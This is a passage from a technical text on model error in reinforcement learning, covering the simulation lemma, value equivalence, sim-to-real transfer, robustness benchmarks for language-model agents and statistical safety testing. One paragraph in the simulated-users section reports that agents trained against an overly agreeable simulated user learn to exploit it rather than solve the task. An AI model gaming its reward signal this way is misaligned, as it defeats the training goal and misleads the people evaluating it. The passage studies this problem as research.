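Each round of the computation solves a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. Ferns and colleagues give a total running time, for one MDP, that grows with |A||S|⁴ log|S| times the number of rounds. With 1,000 states, five actions, γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01 on their scale from 0 to 1, the computation takes on the order of 10¹⁶ operations. Comparing two MDPs directly requires |S₁| × |S₂| pairs of states, while joining them into one MDP first requires (|S₁| + |S₂|)². For MDPs of equal size, direct comparison reduces the number of pairs by only a factor of four. If all transitions are deterministic, each transport problem has only one possible plan and the computation is much faster.

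The formula also requires the rewards and transition probabilities of both environments. Someone who has them for the target can usually find its best policy by value iteration, with less computation than the metric requires. The metric is more useful when it serves several purposes, such as sorting a library of tasks or deciding which part of a simulator to improve, both of which Tao and colleagues suggest.

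If the probabilities are unknown, samples can replace them, but the guarantee then requires a great deal of data. Tao and colleagues give a sufficient number of samples for each state and action,

ln(2/α) γ²R̄²|S|² / (2ε²(1−γ)⁴),

for an error of at most ε in the distance with probability 1−α. For 20 states, γ = 0.9, R̄ = 1, an error of 1 and 95 percent confidence, this is about six million. Even that is too low for the stated confidence, because the derivation applies the confidence level to one transition probability at a time. With five actions, the two MDPs have 4,000 such probabilities, and covering all of them at once roughly triples the number. By comparison, the theorem of Agarwal and colleagues needs on the order of a thousand samples per state and action, leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor, to find a policy in the target that loses at most 1.

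## Which model errors affect decisions

Two models can have the same ε_R and ε_T but differ greatly in usefulness. The effect of an error depends on how often the policy reaches the states where it occurs and, for transition errors, on how much the next states with incorrect probabilities differ in value.

### Weighting errors by visits and value

The derivation of the standard simulation lemma added and subtracted the average of V under the model's probabilities. If we use the average of V̂ under the true probabilities instead, we get

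V(s) − V̂(s) = e(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) [ V(s′) − V̂(s′) ], where

e(s) = r(s) − r̂(s) + γ Σ [ P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s) ] V̂(s′).

This is a Bellman equation for the true environment, with the one-step error e in place of the reward. The value difference is therefore the expected discounted sum of the one-step errors that the policy meets in the true environment. Let d(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, and let e(s,a) be the one-step error for that action. Then

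V(s₀) − V̂(s₀) = Σ d(s,a) e(s,a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. This is an identity, so nothing is lost to worst-case assumptions. Another exact version takes the visits from the model and the next-state values from the true environment.

The table applies the identity to three machines at γ = 0.99. Each machine yields a reward of 1 per step while it works, and each model has one error. The effect column is γ times the product of the three columns before it.

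| Error in the model | Total variation | Discounted visits | Value gap between the confused states | Effect on value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A display turns red or green at random, but the model always predicts green | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| An attempt to start the machine earns nothing and succeeds half the time, but the model predicts that it always succeeds | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| The machine fails for good with probability 0.01 per step, but the model predicts that it never fails | 0.01 | 50.25 | 100 | 49.75 |

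The display error occurs at every step and is fifty times larger than the failure error, but it has no effect because a working machine has the same value whatever its display shows. For an error of that size, even Lobel and Parr's exact worst-case bound allows a difference of 98.

### Why accuracy on past data is not enough

The visits d(s,a) in the identity depend on the policy, and the relevant policy is the one the planner will choose using the model. The states where the model most needs to be accurate therefore depend on the model itself.

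Suppose that running a machine normally earns 0.8 per step forever, while overloading it earns 1 and breaks it at once. The model's only error is that it treats overloading as safe. The operator has never overloaded the machine, so the model correctly predicts every step in the operator's records. It also correctly values normal running at 80, but it values overloading at 100. The planner therefore overloads the machine and earns 1 in total, losing 79 compared with normal running. Planning raised the error's weight from 0 under the operator's policy to 1.

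A planner picks the policy with the highest value in the model, which is the true value plus the model's error, so it systematically favours policies whose value the model overestimates. The more policies it can search, the more likely it is to find one of these.

A model can also be too pessimistic. If overloading were safe but the model treated it as ruinous, the planner would choose normal running and lose 20. This kind of error can persist indefinitely because the policy never visits the states that would correct it, whereas an optimistic error shows up as soon as someone runs the chosen policy.

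In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Christoph Dann, Yishay Mansour and Mehryar Mohri use a coverage constant κ to measure how well past data cover future policies. For every policy of interest, the discounted number of visits to each state and action must be at most κ times that pair's share of the data. The value difference is then at most κ times the average size of the one-step error on the data. If one recorded step in a thousand is an overload, κ is at least 1,000. A model that gets only those steps wrong is correct on 99.9 percent of the records but overstates the value of overloading by 99. If the records contain no overloads, no finite κ exists, and the data place no limit on the value difference.

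### Models that only have to get values right

In the one-step error, the transition probabilities appear only through an average of next-state values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build a definition on this. Take a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a number to each state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to these sets if, for every policy and function chosen, they give the same Bellman update in every state:

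r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) v(s′).

Fewer models are acceptable as the sets of policies and functions grow. With ten states, two actions and known rewards, a model has 180 free numbers, nine for each state and action. Requiring it to be right about one non-constant function for every policy adds one equation per state and action, which leaves at most 160 free numbers. A second function leaves at most 140, unless it is a combination of the first and a constant. After nine such functions, only the true model remains. Two policies are enough to cover every policy, one that always takes the first action and one that always takes the second. If only one of these is in the set, the model can be wrong about the other action in any way.

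The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that makes the recorded data most probable. Grimm and colleagues prove that this can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. In an example from *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, an agent must choose between two programs, and each program's log contains one bit for success and ten irrelevant bits. The first program succeeds with probability 0.8, and its other bits are 1 with probability 0.1. For the second program, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9. The model can fit only one probability per program, shared by all eleven bits. Maximum likelihood sets it to about 0.16 for the first program and 0.85 for the second, so the agent picks the worse program every time. The same model fitted only to the success bit gets 0.8 and 0.3, so the agent picks the better one.

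If the requirement covers all policies and all functions, however, the model must again be perfect. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by requiring only that the model give each policy its correct value. Many models can meet this requirement even when it covers every policy, and the best policy in any of them is also best in the true environment. If part of the state, such as the machine's display, never affects the value of any policy, the model may give that part any behaviour.

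It is enough for a model to give the right values for deterministic policies, and still more models meet this requirement. Suppose that in the true environment, action a earns 1 and ends the process, while b earns 0.5 and ends it. In the model, b is unchanged, but a earns 0.1 and returns to the same state. At γ = 0.9, always choosing a is worth 1 and choosing b is worth 0.5 in both, so the model ranks the two actions correctly. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each step is worth 0.75 in the true environment and about 0.55 in the model. Leaving even one deterministic policy out of the requirement can lead to a worse choice of policy, since the omitted one may be the only optimal one.

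Grimm and colleagues use this theory to explain the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and Atari games by planning with a learned model. Under mild assumptions, MuZero's training minimises an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. A modification based on this analysis gave a small but significant improvement on Atari games. The coverage problem remains, though, because in practice a learner can check values only for policies on which it has data. A model that is right about all of those policies can still be wrong about a new one that planning finds.

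### When a wrong model still gives the best decisions

A model does not even have to get values right if its errors leave the ranking of actions unchanged. The action-gap condition guarantees this when the errors are small, but large errors can be harmless too. Let g(s,a) = V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s,a) be the true cost of choosing a instead of the best action, and let ĝ(s,a) be the same quantity in the model. In *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* (Anand, Kordabad and colleagues, 2024), the condition is that some strictly increasing function α, with α(0) = 0, satisfies

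ĝ(s,a) ≥ α(g(s,a)) for every state and action.

Under mild technical assumptions, this condition is necessary and sufficient for every action that is best in the model to be best in reality. It is sufficient because an action with positive true regret must also have positive regret in the model, so it cannot be best there. To show that it is necessary, let α₀(x) be the smallest model regret among all actions whose true regret is at least x. If every action that is best in the model is truly best, then α₀(x) is positive for every positive x, and we can choose a strictly increasing α that lies below it.

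Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, add an upper bound of the same kind, so that the two sets of best actions coincide. They also rewrite the condition in terms of transition probabilities. The general condition comes close to restating the goal, and checking it requires the true optimal values. A simpler sufficient condition says more about what to model. For some constant Δ,

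Σ P(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′) − Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′) = Δ for every state and action.

All optimal values in the model are then too low by the same amount, γΔ/(1−γ), so no decision changes. When Δ = 0, the condition is value equivalence for every policy and the single function V⋆. In the ten-state example, it leaves up to 160 of the 180 numbers free.

A deterministic model can therefore give optimal decisions in a random environment by predicting a next state whose value equals the average value of the true next states. Such a state always exists if V⋆ is continuous and the possible next states form a connected set. This state often differs from the average next state, which is what ordinary regression predicts.

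Anand and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a simulated battery. The charge lies between 0 and 1. At each step the controller buys or sells up to 0.25, then a random imbalance changes the charge by up to 0.05. Buying costs twice what selling earns, and leaving the permitted range carries a heavy penalty. A model that predicts the average next charge exactly leads to a policy far from optimal, because the best policy often runs the battery close to empty, where the imbalance matters most, and the average leaves out the imbalance. In a second version, the reward has a sharp peak at half charge. A model that satisfies the sufficient condition with Δ = 0.11 is continuous and defined everywhere but nonlinear, although the battery's average behaviour is linear. With Δ = 0.15, the condition has no solution for some states and actions.

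Anand and colleagues also tested the idea on heat pumps in a simulated house in Trondheim, Norway, built from measurements of a real one. The controller balances electricity costs against comfort. Its model matched the simulated house exactly, except that it left out the random noise. Finding the optimal values would have taken too much computation, so they adjusted the model by reinforcement learning over 90 simulated days. Performance improved by about 9 percent on average, although the starting model already predicted the average temperatures correctly. Some of the gain may be unrelated to the noise, because the controller plans only 12 hours ahead and adjusting the model can also compensate for that short horizon.

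Ordinary fitting, which trains a model to predict the average next state, is optimal when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. It is nearly optimal when a smooth system settles into a narrow range around a target, as in many robotics tasks. It tends to fall further short when the objective is money or energy and the best policy operates at the system's limits.

### Tuning a simulator for real performance

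If a simulator's accuracy matters only as a means to good decisions, one could tune the simulator directly for the decisions it produces. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method with two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy in the simulator. The outer loop runs that policy in the real environment and changes the simulator's parameters in the direction that improves the real reward.

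The outer loop must compute how a change in the simulator would change the trained policy. At the end of training, the gradient of the simulated reward with respect to the policy's parameters is zero. A small change in the simulator makes this gradient nonzero, and the implicit function theorem gives the change in the policy that returns it to zero. The policy does not have to finish training between simulator updates, as long as it adapts faster than the simulator changes.

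In one test, a policy had to hold a small quadcopter at a chosen point. A second copy of the simulator, with the quadcopter's mass set to 33 grams, stood in for the real environment. The training simulator started with half that mass, and a policy trained in it made the quadcopter hover in the wrong place. After tuning, the policy performed almost optimally, even though the simulator's mass was still wrong. Many parameter settings can give equally good policies, and Anand and colleagues suggest choosing the most realistic of them.

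Training the policy further in the real environment also narrowed the gap, so this test does not show that tuning the simulator is better. Tuning the simulator may take less work when it has a few physical parameters and the policy is a large neural network. But an incorrect mass value that works for hovering may fail in another manoeuvre.

### Searching for the policies a simulator misjudges

Dann, Mansour and Mohri deal with the planner's choice of policy before it happens. They treat simulator learning as a game in which one player picks a policy whose value the simulator gets as wrong as possible, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that worst error. Searching over all policies directly is usually infeasible, so they turn the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. They define an Error-MDP, which has the states, actions and transitions of the true environment,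 but whose reward is the simulator's one-step error in Wasserstein distance. Suppose that, for every policy considered, the values of two states in the simulator differ by at most L_v times the distance between the states. The largest value difference for any of these policies is then at most

γ L_v × (the optimal value in the Error-MDP).

This follows from replacing each one-step error in the visit-weighted identity with an upper bound. The algorithm repeatedly estimates where the simulator is wrong, runs a policy to collect data there, and retrains the simulator.

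The bound omits part of the identity, because the Wasserstein distance ignores whether the states the simulator confuses differ in value. If the simulator models a television's static badly, a policy that keeps the agent in front of that television could collect a large reward in the Error-MDP, even though the static affects no decision. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* uses the same example to argue that a simulator should ignore such noise. The game over true value differences would ignore the static, but the practical version may not.

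The experiments are nevertheless encouraging. They covered five simulated control tasks with 3 to 23 state variables, where the original training data contained few examples of sensitive situations such as ground contact and joints at their limits. The new method reduced the prediction error in these situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with maximum likelihood. In a pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, but the error in sensitive situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081. Part of the improvement must come from better data, because the new method collected additional data while the baseline used only the original records.

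A second experiment tested how useful the learned simulators were for making decisions. Each method learned a simulator from a million steps in the target environment, which was itself a standard simulated task. A new policy then trained only in that simulator. With the new method, the policies came close to the best possible reward on all four tasks. The baseline collected its data with a policy that maximised reward, and the policies trained in its simulator failed on three of the four. An agent that only pursues reward sees little of what happens when things go wrong, so a simulator learned from its data has gaps that a later planner can exploit.

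### Predicting only the choice

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* leaves the most out of the model. It concerns AI agents that write machine-learning programs, run them and keep the best. A run can take hours, so some agents use a language model to predict how a program would behave. The paper instead proposes a "world reward model", which predicts only which of two programs would score higher.

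A predicted run is computed from the task and the code, so it adds no information about the winner. Choosing based on a prediction therefore cannot beat the best possible direct choice from the same inputs. A real model of limited size may still choose better by predicting first, because working through the prediction may help it use those inputs.

The paper's model, ForeCritic, has nine billion parameters and was trained on 5,000 pairs of programs labelled by their actual test scores. On 12,438 other pairs, it chose the better program 79.4 percent of the time, up from 54.5 percent before training. General-purpose language models scored between 53 and 62 percent. On the 501 pairs in which neither program appeared in its training data, ForeCritic scored 71.5 percent. The next table compares the results of three agents when ForeCritic, their original methods, or Jev made the choices. Jev is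 a selector that is right on 56 percent of pairs.

| Agent | Original score | Score with Jev | Score with ForeCritic | Original time (seconds) | Time with ForeCritic (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 | 3,164 | 725 |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 | 3,711 | 497 |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 | 4,111 | 884 |

These are averages over ten tasks with one run each, so small differences in score mean little, but the savings in time are large. Unlike the general-purpose models, ForeCritic had learned from thousands of real results, so comparing them does not show that skipping the prediction caused the gain in accuracy. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained on the same 5,000 pairs to predict whole runs.

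An accurate model can still lead to a bad decision if it predicts the wrong quantity. Suppose one program always scores 0.6, and another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second program wins more often, but its average score is only 0.31. ForeCritic learned to predict which program would score higher, so even a perfect version of it would lead us to choose the second.

### What an agent with many goals has to know

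Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have an accurate model of its environment. Here "world model" means an estimate of every transition probability, with a bound on the error. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators.

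The theorem assumes a finite environment with at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and does not randomise. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1−η times the best possible. Its behaviour then determines an estimate of each transition probability P with an error of at most

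√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−η)) ).

The proof infers the probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, to find how often a repairable machine fails, we give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press button a first and then see at most k failures in the next 100 steps in which the machine is running, or press button b first and then see more than k. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. If it switches from b to a when k reaches about 10, the failure probability is about 0.1. We don't need to look inside the agent to learn this. The theorem shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, and the agent need not have a separate component that simulates the machine.

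Richens and colleagues prove that even when an agent behaves optimally on goals for the very next step, its behaviour gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. The agent only needs to rank the actions to choose the one most likely to succeed, and the ranking does not determine the probabilities.

Agents with deeper goals can still be ignorant of rare events. With n = 101 and η = 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.045 for a transition of probability 0.1. For a transition of probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which exceeds the probability itself, so the agent may treat the event as impossible. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 for that event would take goals about 22,000 subgoals deep. A transition this rare can roughly halve a policy's value, as in the failing machine example.

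Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomise, provided η is below one half, and to environments that the agent observes only in part. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals, only those that offer a choice between two sequences, and that the error then shrinks roughly like (log n)/n.

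The theorem is compatible with value equivalence because proper value equivalence holds the reward function fixed, and many wrong models can give every policy its correct value under one reward function. Suppose the model must also give correct values when the reward is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, for each state in turn. The value of a policy is then its expected discounted number of visits to that state. These numbers, taken over every starting state, determine the policy's transition probabilities. Repeating the calculation with a policy for each action recovers the whole model, so a model that gives correct values under enough different reward functions must be exactly correct. Richens and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from behaviour alone, without assuming that the agent computes any values.

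How much a model can leave out therefore depends on how many tasks it is used for. The model that always predicts a green display is perfect for an owner who only wants the machine to run. If the owner later asks an agent to stop the machine whenever the display turns red, the same model is inadequate because it predicts that the agent will never need to act.

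## What simulators and real deployments show

Nobody knows all of the real world's transition probabilities, so engineers who train a policy in a simulator usually find out how well it transfers by running it, first in other simulators and then in the real environment.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the real world the reality gap. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. The performance gap is the value difference, with the simulator as the model. For the robot's dynamics, they define the reality gap as the average distance between simulated and real next-state distributions. They define it the same way for perception, using sensor readings instead of next-state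 distributions. They leave the choice of distance open.

The reality gap can be large while the performance gap is small. Suppose a robot arm has three steps to get within a centimetre of a target one metre away. At each step the policy measures the remaining distance and commands a move of that length. The simulated arm moves exactly as commanded, but the real arm covers only 80 percent of the distance. From every position except the target, the simulated and real next positions differ, so the L1 distance between the next-state distributions is 2, the largest possible. The real arm is still only 20 centimetres away after one step, 4 after two and 0.8 after three, so the policy succeeds in both environments. A policy that measured the distance once and sent a single command would leave the real arm 20 centimetres short.

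Feedback keeps the errors from building up. In Asadi and colleagues' bound, the constant K̄ describes how much a gap grows from one step to the next. With this controller K̄ is 0, because the simulated arm reaches the same point wherever it starts. By contrast, an error of 0.01 in one transition distribution halves the value for the machine that can fail.

If the distance is L1 and the average weights each state and action by how often the policy visits it in reality, the visit-weighted identity limits the performance gap to

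γV_max/(2(1−γ)) × the average distance,

provided that rewards and sensor readings match. But measuring this average requires running the policy in the real environment, and anyone who does that can measure its performance directly.

A policy can have a small performance gap and still perform badly. Aljalbout and colleagues write the objective of transfer as minimising this gap, but a robot that never moves would have a gap of zero because it fails equally in both environments. A small gap is useful because it lets engineers trust simulated results when they choose between policies.

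One easily overlooked cause of the reality gap is the battery. Its voltage drops under load and with age, which weakens the motors, but simulators rarely model it. Engineers can reduce the gap by measuring the robot's physical parameters, training a neural network to correct the simulator's predictions, or choosing sensors that are easier to simulate, such as depth sensors instead of colour cameras. The policy has to tolerate whatever gap remains.

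### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation is a common way to train such a policy. Training draws new parameters ξ, such as masses, friction or motor strength, for each simulated episode, and looks for the policy with the highest average value over the resulting environments M_ξ:

max_π E_ξ[ V^π in M_ξ ].

Suppose the engineer knows only that the arm moves k times the commanded distance, where k is between 0.5 and 2. A policy that commands a fraction c of the remaining distance multiplies that distance by |1 − ck| at each step. Training with k = 1 gives c = 1, which reaches the target in one step in the simulator. If k is really 2, the arm overshoots by a metre, overshoots again on the way back, and never settles.

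If training draws k uniformly from the range and minimises the average squared distance after one step, the best c is 5/7, or about 0.71. For any k in the range, at most 64 percent of the distance then remains after each step, so the arm always approaches the target. But the policy is slower when k is 1, since 29 percent of the distance remains after the first step instead of none. If k is above 2.8, the arm moves further away with every step.

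A policy with memory can do better, because it can infer k from how far the arm goes on the first move and then get the second command exactly right. Randomisation can therefore train a policy to identify its environment as well as to tolerate variation. Unlike robust planning, randomisation optimises average performance, so a rare but dangerous value of ξ may have little influence on the trained policy.

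### Training in several simulators

Randomising a simulator's parameters does not change its equations or how it computes contacts. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains one policy in several simulators at once. In its experiments, a simulated humanoid robot learned to imitate 14 human motions, and an attempt counted as a failure if the body's average position error ever exceeded half a metre. The table gives success rates in percent. No policy was trained in MuJoCo, the simulator in the last column.

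| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100 | 32.1 | 50.0 |
| IsaacSim | 14.3 | 95.7 | 3.6 |
| Genesis | 4.3 | 72.1 | 12.1 |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40.0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| All three | 92.9 | 100 | 56.4 |

Training in all three simulators gave the best result in MuJoCo. The paper's headline improvement of 52.8 percentage points is over training in IsaacSim alone, the worst of the three. The improvement over IsaacGym alone is 6.4 points. Adding a simulator does not always help. The policy trained in IsaacSim and Genesis did slightly worse in MuJoCo than the one trained only in Genesis. Training in one simulator after another worked less well than training in all of them at once, apparently because later training undid what the policy had learned earlier.

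Success rates also depend on the direction of transfer. Policies trained in IsaacGym succeeded 32.1 percent of the time in IsaacSim, but those trained in IsaacSim succeeded only 14.3 percent of the time in IsaacGym. The L1 and Wasserstein distances between two simulators are the same in both directions, so they cannot predict this difference without information about the policies.

Lei and colleagues also offer a theorem that a mixture of simulators has a smaller gap to reality than any single one. They start from a simulation lemma in Wasserstein distance, which assumes that values change gradually with the state. They then assume that some weighted mixture of the simulators' transition probabilities is strictly closer to reality than the best single simulator, and that their mixture uses those weights. Suppose that a machine never fails in one simulator and fails with probability 0.02 per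 step in another. If the true probability is 0.01, an equal mixture is exactly right. If it is 0.001, the equal mixture is nine times as far from the truth as the first simulator. Choosing the right weights therefore requires knowledge of the real environment. In the proof, they also treat the best single simulator's worst-case bound as its actual gap, which may be smaller.

The theorem's mixture also differs from the one used in training. In the theorem, every step draws from the averaged probabilities, so the machine fails with probability 0.01 per step and the value is 50.3 at γ = 0.99. In training, each episode stays in one simulator, so the average value is the mean of the two simulators' values, (100 + 33.6)/2 = 66.8.

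Finally, Lei and colleagues ran policies trained in several simulators, with randomised parameters, on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. They report that every deployment succeeded, but not how many trials they ran or how policies trained in a single simulator performed on the same robot. The number of trials matters because even ten successes in ten trials would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74 percent. The results therefore show that transfer to the robot is possible, but not how much the additional simulators contributed.

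### Language-model agents

Language models increasingly act as agents that call external tools, such as a weather service or a booking system. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, propose treating the difference between their benchmarks and real use as a reality gap. They sort it into four parts:

- **Observation:** users make typing errors or write in other languages.
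- **Action:** the agent has to choose among tools with similar names or functions.
- **Transition:** calls time out or return incomplete data.
- **Reward:** real use has costs, such as fees and delays, that the benchmark ignores.

Their main example comes from Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, who translated the requests in an English benchmark into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo. Each task is a single request with several candidate tools. The tools stayed in English, and a call counted as correct only if the tool and all its parameter values matched the expected answer exactly. Liu and colleagues give these error rates, in percent:

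| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |

In Chinese and Hindi, the models mostly interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in values, such as city names, in the user's language instead of English. When Luo and colleagues translated the request but left these values in English, GPT-5 did about as well as, or better than, it did on the English requests. Igbo requests produced fewer mismatches of this kind but were misinterpreted more often. Telling the model to use English values or translating the request first helped, but neither fully restored the English results. Some of the remaining errors come from the scoring,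 which requires an exact match. If "queen-size bed" becomes "large bed" in translation, an agent that asks for a large bed is marked wrong.

These gaps can change which model looks best. Someone who chose by the English column would pick Granite, which has an error rate of 4 percent in English but 40.5 percent in Chinese. GPT-5, second worst in English, is best in Chinese at 28.5 percent. The policy loss from choosing by the English benchmark is therefore 12 percentage points. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of current error rates.

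*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested all four kinds of gap on OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 models with at most 32 billion parameters. It introduced 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a documented failure, into 199 tasks. Typing errors and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, while adding confusing tools typically lowered it by 10 to 20 points. Accuracy fell by about 30 points when the first tool call returned an error, and by about 40 when tool names and descriptions were misleading. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

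Zhou and colleagues classify the misleading names and descriptions as reward disturbances, but these change only the text the agent reads, so in a partially observable MDP they are changes in the observation. Losses from observation changes range from a few points for typing errors to about 40 points for Chinese requests in some models. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models on 15,456 cases and found that disturbing the tools' output caused the largest losses. Knowing which part of the MDP has changed is therefore not enough to predict the loss.

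Zhou and colleagues made the first call fail in every test of this kind, so a 30-point drop does not predict the loss in deployment. If 1 percent of real calls return such an error, and each error lowers the call's chance of success by 30 points, a single call fails 0.3 percentage points more often. But if a task needs 100 calls and fails when any one of them fails, these errors make about 26 percent of otherwise successful tasks fail.

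A simulator without timeouts also lacks the states that follow them. If 1 percent of real calls time out, the total variation error is only 0.01 and the simulation lemma still applies, but its bound has to allow for the agent losing all reward after the first timeout. The actual loss depends on how the agent behaves in states it never met in training, which the simulator cannot test.

Domain randomisation reduced the accuracy lost when tasks were disturbed. Zhou and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on tasks with disturbed requests, tools and descriptions, but no failed calls. Compared with the same training on undisturbed tasks, accuracy on the original tasks was about the same, while the drop caused by misleading descriptions shrank from 45.0 to 33.1 points. The drop caused by failed calls also shrank, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, mainly because the model was more persistent.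 It gave up after an error in about 240 tests, down from 380, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. Persistence is not always desirable, since repeating a payment that timed out could charge the customer twice.

### Simulated users

Agents that hold conversations often train with another language model playing the user. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, bound the resulting performance gap. Let δ_i be the L1 distance between the real and simulated distributions of the user's reply in turn i, averaged over the conversations the agent would have with real users. If no reward exceeds R_max in size and the conversation has H turns, the gap is at most

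R_max Σ_i (H − i) δ_i, for i from 0 to H − 1.

If every δ_i equals δ, the sum is δH(H+1)/2, which is 55δ for ten turns and 210δ for twenty. As in the finite-horizon simulation lemma, the growth is quadratic because an early error can affect every later reward. During training, however, Wang and colleagues give the agent only one score, for its final answer. The same argument then bounds the gap by R_max times the sum of the δ_i, which grows only linearly with the number of turns.

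The state in the bound is the whole conversation so far, so the bound still applies when users' goals are hidden from the agent. But long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so nobody can estimate the distribution of replies to each one by counting.

Wang and colleagues found that an ordinary language model is too agreeable when it simulates a user. It accepts wrong answers and sometimes reveals the correct one, which it is given to play its part. An agent trained with this simulated user learns to exploit it instead of solving the task. To correct this, they trained the simulated user to reproduce what people said in recorded conversations, and agents trained with the corrected version performed better in the experiments. However, those recordings may contain few examples of how people respond to the new agent's mistakes.

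### When a simulator understates danger

For an agent that only maximises reward, overestimating a policy and underestimating its alternative can be equally harmful. With a safety limit, the direction of the error matters more. Suppose a warehouse robot may collide with something in at most 1 percent of its runs. In the real warehouse, a fast policy collides in 2 percent of runs and a slow one in 0.5 percent. If a simulator halves these risks, the fast policy appears to meet the limit, so the operator deploys it and the robot collides twice as often as allowed. If the simulator triples the risks instead, both policies appear to exceed the limit, so the operator keeps the existing system. This loses the benefit of the slow policy but causes no additional collisions.

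Understating risk is more dangerous when the operator searches for the best policy, because the search favours fast policies that only appear safe. Overstating some risks can also do harm. A simulator that exaggerates the danger of braking but not of swerving may lead the robot to swerve. To keep the robot within the limit, the simulator must not understate the risk of the policy the operator chooses.

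A safety margin can ensure this when the size of the error is known. If every policy's simulated cost is within D of its real cost, the operator can require a simulated cost of at most ℓ − D, where ℓ is the real limit. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ is 0.99. A total variation error of 0.0001 can change the expected discounted cost by up to 0.98, according to the exact bound of Lobel and Parr. If the limit is 2, a margin of 0.98 is almost half of it.

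### Testing a policy on data from a safe one

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents Dejavu, a method that doesn't require knowing the simulator's error. It assumes that a safe policy already runs in the real environment. A new candidate policy trains in simulation, and Dejavu estimates the candidate's real cost from the safe policy's records before deciding whether to deploy it.

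The estimate reweights the recorded costs. If the safe policy drives fast with probability 0.1 in some state and the candidate does so with probability 0.2, a recorded fast step there gets a weight of 2. Multiplying the weights of all steps up to a given time corrects for how often the candidate would produce the same sequence. The weighted costs then have the same average as the costs the candidate would incur.

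Dejavu turns this estimate into an upper bound by a form of betting. For each possible average cost m, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the observed costs will be lower. After a cost Y, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(m − Y),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing Y. If the true average is m, the gambler cannot expect to gain, so the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. When the gambler does reach 1/α, Dejavu rules out m. The operator can check the result after every new batch of data and deploy the candidate as soon as the upper bound, plus an allowance for costs after the recorded period, is below the limit.

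For α = 0.025, the gambler has to reach 40. With λ fixed at 1 and no costs in the records, ruling out m = 0.1 takes 39 recorded runs. The scaling depends on the largest weight a run can have, so if that weight is 10 instead of 1, the same real cost corresponds to m = 0.01, and ruling it out takes 371 runs. Weights multiply across the steps of a run, so ten steps with a weight of 2 each give a total weight of 1,024. The method therefore works best for candidates that behave much like the safe policy.

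An operator may want to test many candidate policies over the years. In its simplest version, the method allots half of the total permitted failure probability to the first test, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and so on. These fractions add up to 1, so the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays within the total, however many tests the operator runs. Dejavu also reuses data and unused probability to make later tests easier to pass.

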